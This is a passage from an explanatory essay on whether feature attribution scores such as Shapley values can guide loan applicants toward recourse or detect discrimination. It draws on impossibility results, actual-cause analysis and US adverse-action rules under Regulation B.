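The theorem concerns someone who uses the scores to guess which of two ways the model behaves near the applicant's current value, such as whether the output would rise or fall as income increased. In the worst case, no method of guessing does better than chance. A method that recognises one kind of behaviour at least 80% of the time, whatever the model, recognises the other at most 20% of the time for some models. A corollary in the paper applies this to *recourse*, which means finding changes that would get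 the applicant a better decision.

The result depends on three assumptions:

- The feature takes continuous values, or at least many different ones.
- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with a wide choice of behaviour elsewhere.

Moderately sized neural networks meet the third assumption, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The theorem also concerns only the worst-case model in the class, so scores may still be informative about a typical one.

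Bilodeau and colleagues tested typical models by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approvals. They used feature attributions to guess whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. Guesses based on SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. On the tabular datasets, plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better.

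The theorem does not apply directly to our loan rules, which treat income only as low or adequate. A lender could also require that its risk score never rise with income, so the applicant would know that a raise could not worsen the score. But the score could still stay the same for the first few thousand dollars of extra income, so the applicant would not know whether a small raise would help.

In our example, the scores are 1/2 and 1/2 under both the two-check rule and the joint rule, so an applicant who guesses from the scores alone will guess the same way under both. If she guesses 80% of the time that one correction is enough, she will be right 80% of the time under the joint rule and 20% under the two-check rule.

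Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model on altered inputs. For the loan rule, this takes three runs, one with income corrected, one with debts corrected and one with both corrected. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,023 combinations to try, which is easy for a computer, but finely graded features require much more computation. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to check, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a 5% change in ten features moves a fairly smooth model's output by more than 1%.

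### Scores as directions

An applicant might instead treat the scores as a guide to what she should change, and divide her effort between income and debts in the same proportions. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) study this use of attributions in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. They call a method *recourse sensitive* if it points towards a change that the person can make and that would achieve her goal, whenever such a change exists. They call it *robust* if small differences between applicants never cause sudden jumps in the attribution.

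Suppose our applicant can change her figures by at most $7,000, measured as a straight-line distance with income on one axis and debts on the other. Under the joint rule, she can get the loan by changing either figure by $6,000. If she follows the even split, she will raise her income and cut her debts by about $4,950 each, and the lender will refuse her again.

Under the two-check rule, she has to change both figures by $6,000, a straight-line distance of about $8,485, which is more than the $7,000 she can manage. If she could manage $9,000, the even split would point in the right direction, but only because her two shortfalls are equal. So the even split misleads her under the two-check rule if she takes it to mean that fixing one problem is enough, and under the joint rule if she takes it as advice to work on both.

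We could replace the scores with the nearest file that the lender would approve. This is always recourse sensitive, but under the joint rule it isn't robust, because a $200 difference in income can reverse the advice. An applicant who owes $26,000 is closer to approval on income if they earn $24,100, but closer on debts if they earn $23,900.

No other method avoids this problem under the joint rule. If changes are limited to $7,000, someone who earns $24,000 and owes $28,000 can be approved only by raising her income, while someone who earns $22,000 and owes $26,000 can be approved only by cutting her debts. If we gradually change the first file into the second, passing through our applicant's, a robust attribution has to shift from income to debts without a jump. At some point along the way, following it must leave the applicant refused.

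The two-check rule has no such conflict. Its approved files form a *convex* region, meaning that every file on a straight line between two approved files is also approved. Fokkema and colleagues prove that each refused file then has a single nearest approved file, and that the advice changes gradually with the applicant's figures. In this respect, an overdetermined refusal is easier to explain than one that needed both grounds.

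Their more general main theorem assumes that the person's goal depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, that the goal is sometimes reachable and not always already met, and that there is enough room to move. For any such goal, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust. Not every model has this problem, but it can arise in a function as simple as *x*². To increase *x*² by a set amount with a limited change in *x*, people far enough to the left of zero must move left, and those far enough to the right must move right. Near zero, either direction works. A robust attribution can't jump from one direction to the other, so somewhere in between it must equal zero, which gives the person no direction to move.

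They also describe a program that rejects photographs if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. For one rejected photograph, the gradient methods scored every pixel zero, although a darker background would have got it accepted. They suggest giving people a set of options instead of one attribution. For the joint rule, the options would be raising your income or cutting your debts.

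### The reply that attributions answer a different question

A defender of attributions can say that these results judge them on a task they weren't designed for. Shapley values divide a difference in output among the features and do not predict what would happen if an applicant earned $6,000 more, so it isn't surprising that people who use them for that do badly. Fokkema and colleagues start from a similar point, that people with different goals need different explanations.

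This is a good defence of the formula, and it also identifies something the scores can show. Interventional values give no credit to features the model ignores, so a developer who finds a large score for postcode knows that the program responds to postcodes, whichever loan rule it uses.

The defence works less well for a lender that sends the scores to applicants. The scores divide the difference between the model's output for a refused applicant and its output for an average customer, which is not what she asked about. If the lender knows that she will probably use the letter to decide what to do next, it should tell her what she could do, or at least warn her that the scores don't show this.

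### A protected trait as one of two grounds

The choice of report also matters when someone checks a lender for discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a low income or is a woman. An auditor takes the file of a refused woman who earns $24,000, changes only her sex and reruns the lender's program. It still refuses the application because her income is low, so on the but-for test her sex made no difference. The Old Boys' Club Bank would pass the same audit in Alice's case.

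An audit of every applicant would find the problem but could badly underestimate its size. If 500 women apply, the lender refuses them all. If 20% of them have low incomes, changing the sex in their files reverses 400 decisions. If 90% have low incomes, it reverses only 50. The lender applies the same rule in both cases, but the audit finds less evidence of it when more of the women also have low incomes.

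The auditor can expose the rule by correcting every other problem in the file before changing the applicant's sex. The program then refuses a woman with an adequate income and approves a man with the same income. This test misses a lender that penalizes women only when their incomes are low, but the ordinary audit catches such a lender. An auditor who doesn't know the rule needs both tests and, if there are more than two grounds for refusal, tests that correct only some of the other problems.

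Attributions have an advantage over the but-for audit here. If the baseline is a man with an adequate income, being a woman gets a Shapley value of 1/2 under both versions of the rule, including the one where the audit finds nothing. Halpern's 2015 definition also counts being a woman as part of the cause.

However, copies can dilute this score, as they did with the pay figures. If the applicant's title and two other columns each reveal her sex exactly, conditional Shapley values give 20% each to income, the sex column and the three columns that reveal it. An auditor who adds up the four scores related to sex will find 80%, but one who looks for a single large score may miss the influence of sex. If the lender deletes the sex column and its program uses the title instead, changing the applicant's recorded sex has no effect on the program's output.

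US credit law now treats proxies like these differently. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the Act doesn't recognise liability for *disparate impact*, where a neutral rule has unequal effects. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the change took effect on July 21.

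Cullen and Dykman's *CFPB Issues Final Rule Amending Regulation B* explains that neutral criteria can still break the law if a lender designs or applies them as proxies intended to favour or disadvantage a protected group. An attribution can be evidence that a program relies on applicants' titles, but it can't show why someone chose to include them.

### How often decisions are redundant

For a rule like the two-check rule, we can count the redundant refusals, where the applicant had more than one sufficient ground. Our two groups of 1,000 applicants each include 200 people with low incomes and 100 with high debts. In the group where 20 people have both problems, the lender refuses 280, and 7% of the refusals are redundant. In the group where 80 have both, it refuses 220, and 36% are redundant. Redundancy also increases with the number of grounds. If a lender has ten independent grounds and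 each applies to 10% of applicants, about 41% of its refusals have at least two.

These percentages come from invented populations. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds every actual cause of a neural network's prediction under Halpern's 2015 definition, given a causal model of how the input features affect each other. In synthetic tests, 68.7% of 115 predictions had more than one cause, 13.0% had exactly one and 18.3% had none. The 68.7% measures something different from the earlier percentages, so it is not a much higher figure for the same thing.

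On the 2015 definition, our applicant's refusal under the two-check rule has only one cause, the pair of grounds, so it would belong with the 13.0%, while her refusal under the joint rule has two causes and would belong with the 68.7%. The 68.7% is therefore not the share of overdetermined predictions.

The paper's loan example confirms this. A network gives an applicant a default risk of 0.66, above the cut-off of 0.5. High expenses are a cause because changing them lowers the risk to 0.41. Negative cash flow is also a cause, if we hold fixed that the applicant has no unsecured exposure. The applicant therefore has two separate ways to reverse the decision. Neither feature guarantees the high-risk result by itself, although Strobel and colleagues describe multiple causes as "independent reasons". The only minimal sufficient set contains both features.

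The sizes of the causes are more informative. When a cause contains several features, changing only some of them would not have altered the outcome, whatever actual facts we held fixed. Of the 10,885 causes in the synthetic tests, only 52 (0.5%) were single features. About 18.5% had five features or fewer, and 59.4% had eight or fewer.

Even so, we can't conclude that 99.5% of the predictions were overdetermined. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, any six voters form a cause, so this one result has 462 causes. A few predictions like this could account for most of the total number of causes. No single voter was enough to win the election, so a large cause can reflect many small contributions instead of several sufficient grounds.

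Combining the two sets of figures gives a better estimate. Of the 115 predictions, 94 had at least one cause. There were only 52 single-feature causes, so at most 52 predictions had one. At least 42 predictions, or 37% of the 115, therefore had only joint causes. These are redundant in the broad sense that several changes together would have altered the outcome but no single change would have. We can still infer little about real decisions from this figure, because the causal models were random, the networks had learned to imitate other random networks, and an outcome counted as altered whenever the output moved by more than 0.3 in either direction.

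Strobel and colleagues also tried their algorithm on data from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. They trained a network to flag households whose benefits might be wrong and built a causal model with 20 yes-or-no features from the federal eligibility rules. Ten of the features, such as whether a household passes the asset test, follow from the other ten.

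The flagged households in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles. The median profile had 23 causes, and about a third of the causes were single features, compared with 0.5% in the synthetic tests. The network was right 62.8% of the time, while always predicting the more common result would have been right 60.3%. Some single-feature causes may also be useless to a household, since the algorithm can return a feature like "eligible", which nobody can change directly.

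When the researchers ignored the links between features, the median number of causes rose to 50. Of all the causes they found this way, 14.9% would not have removed the flag once they recalculated the features that depend on others. A lender that made the same mistake could recommend changes that would not get the applicant a loan.

These were flags for review, not refusals, and every household in the data was already receiving benefits. But the eligibility rules contain a real example of the two-check structure. In the simplified version that Strobel and colleagues used, a household that doesn't qualify automatically through another benefit must pass tests of gross income, net income and assets. If it fails two, either failure alone is enough for a refusal. To find out how often this happens, we would need records of refused applicants.

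### What US lenders must tell applicants

Regulation B, as quoted in the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), requires a lender's reasons for a refusal to be "specific" and to include the "principal reason(s)". *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, points out that it isn't enough to say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The CFPB's official commentary on the regulation doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but says more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". According to the copy of the regulation published by CustomsMobile, the lender should disclose two factors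 separately if it considered them as distinct.

When a credit score contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022*.

Under both the two-check rule and the joint rule, a letter that follows Regulation B could list income and debts as the reasons. That letter would not help our applicant tell the rules apart any more than the even split did. None of these requirements obliges the lender to say whether each reason was enough by itself to refuse her, or whether she must correct one problem or both. The CFPB's summary of the 2026 amendments mentions no change to the rules on stated reasons.

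The requirement to name factors actually considered does help under the income-first rule. The lender's program never read the applicant's debts, so the lender should list only her income. If it copied its reasons from Shapley values, it would list her debts too.

Listing only four reasons causes another problem when an applicant has more than four grounds that are each sufficient for refusal. If she fails six such checks and the lender lists four, she could correct everything in the letter and still be refused again.
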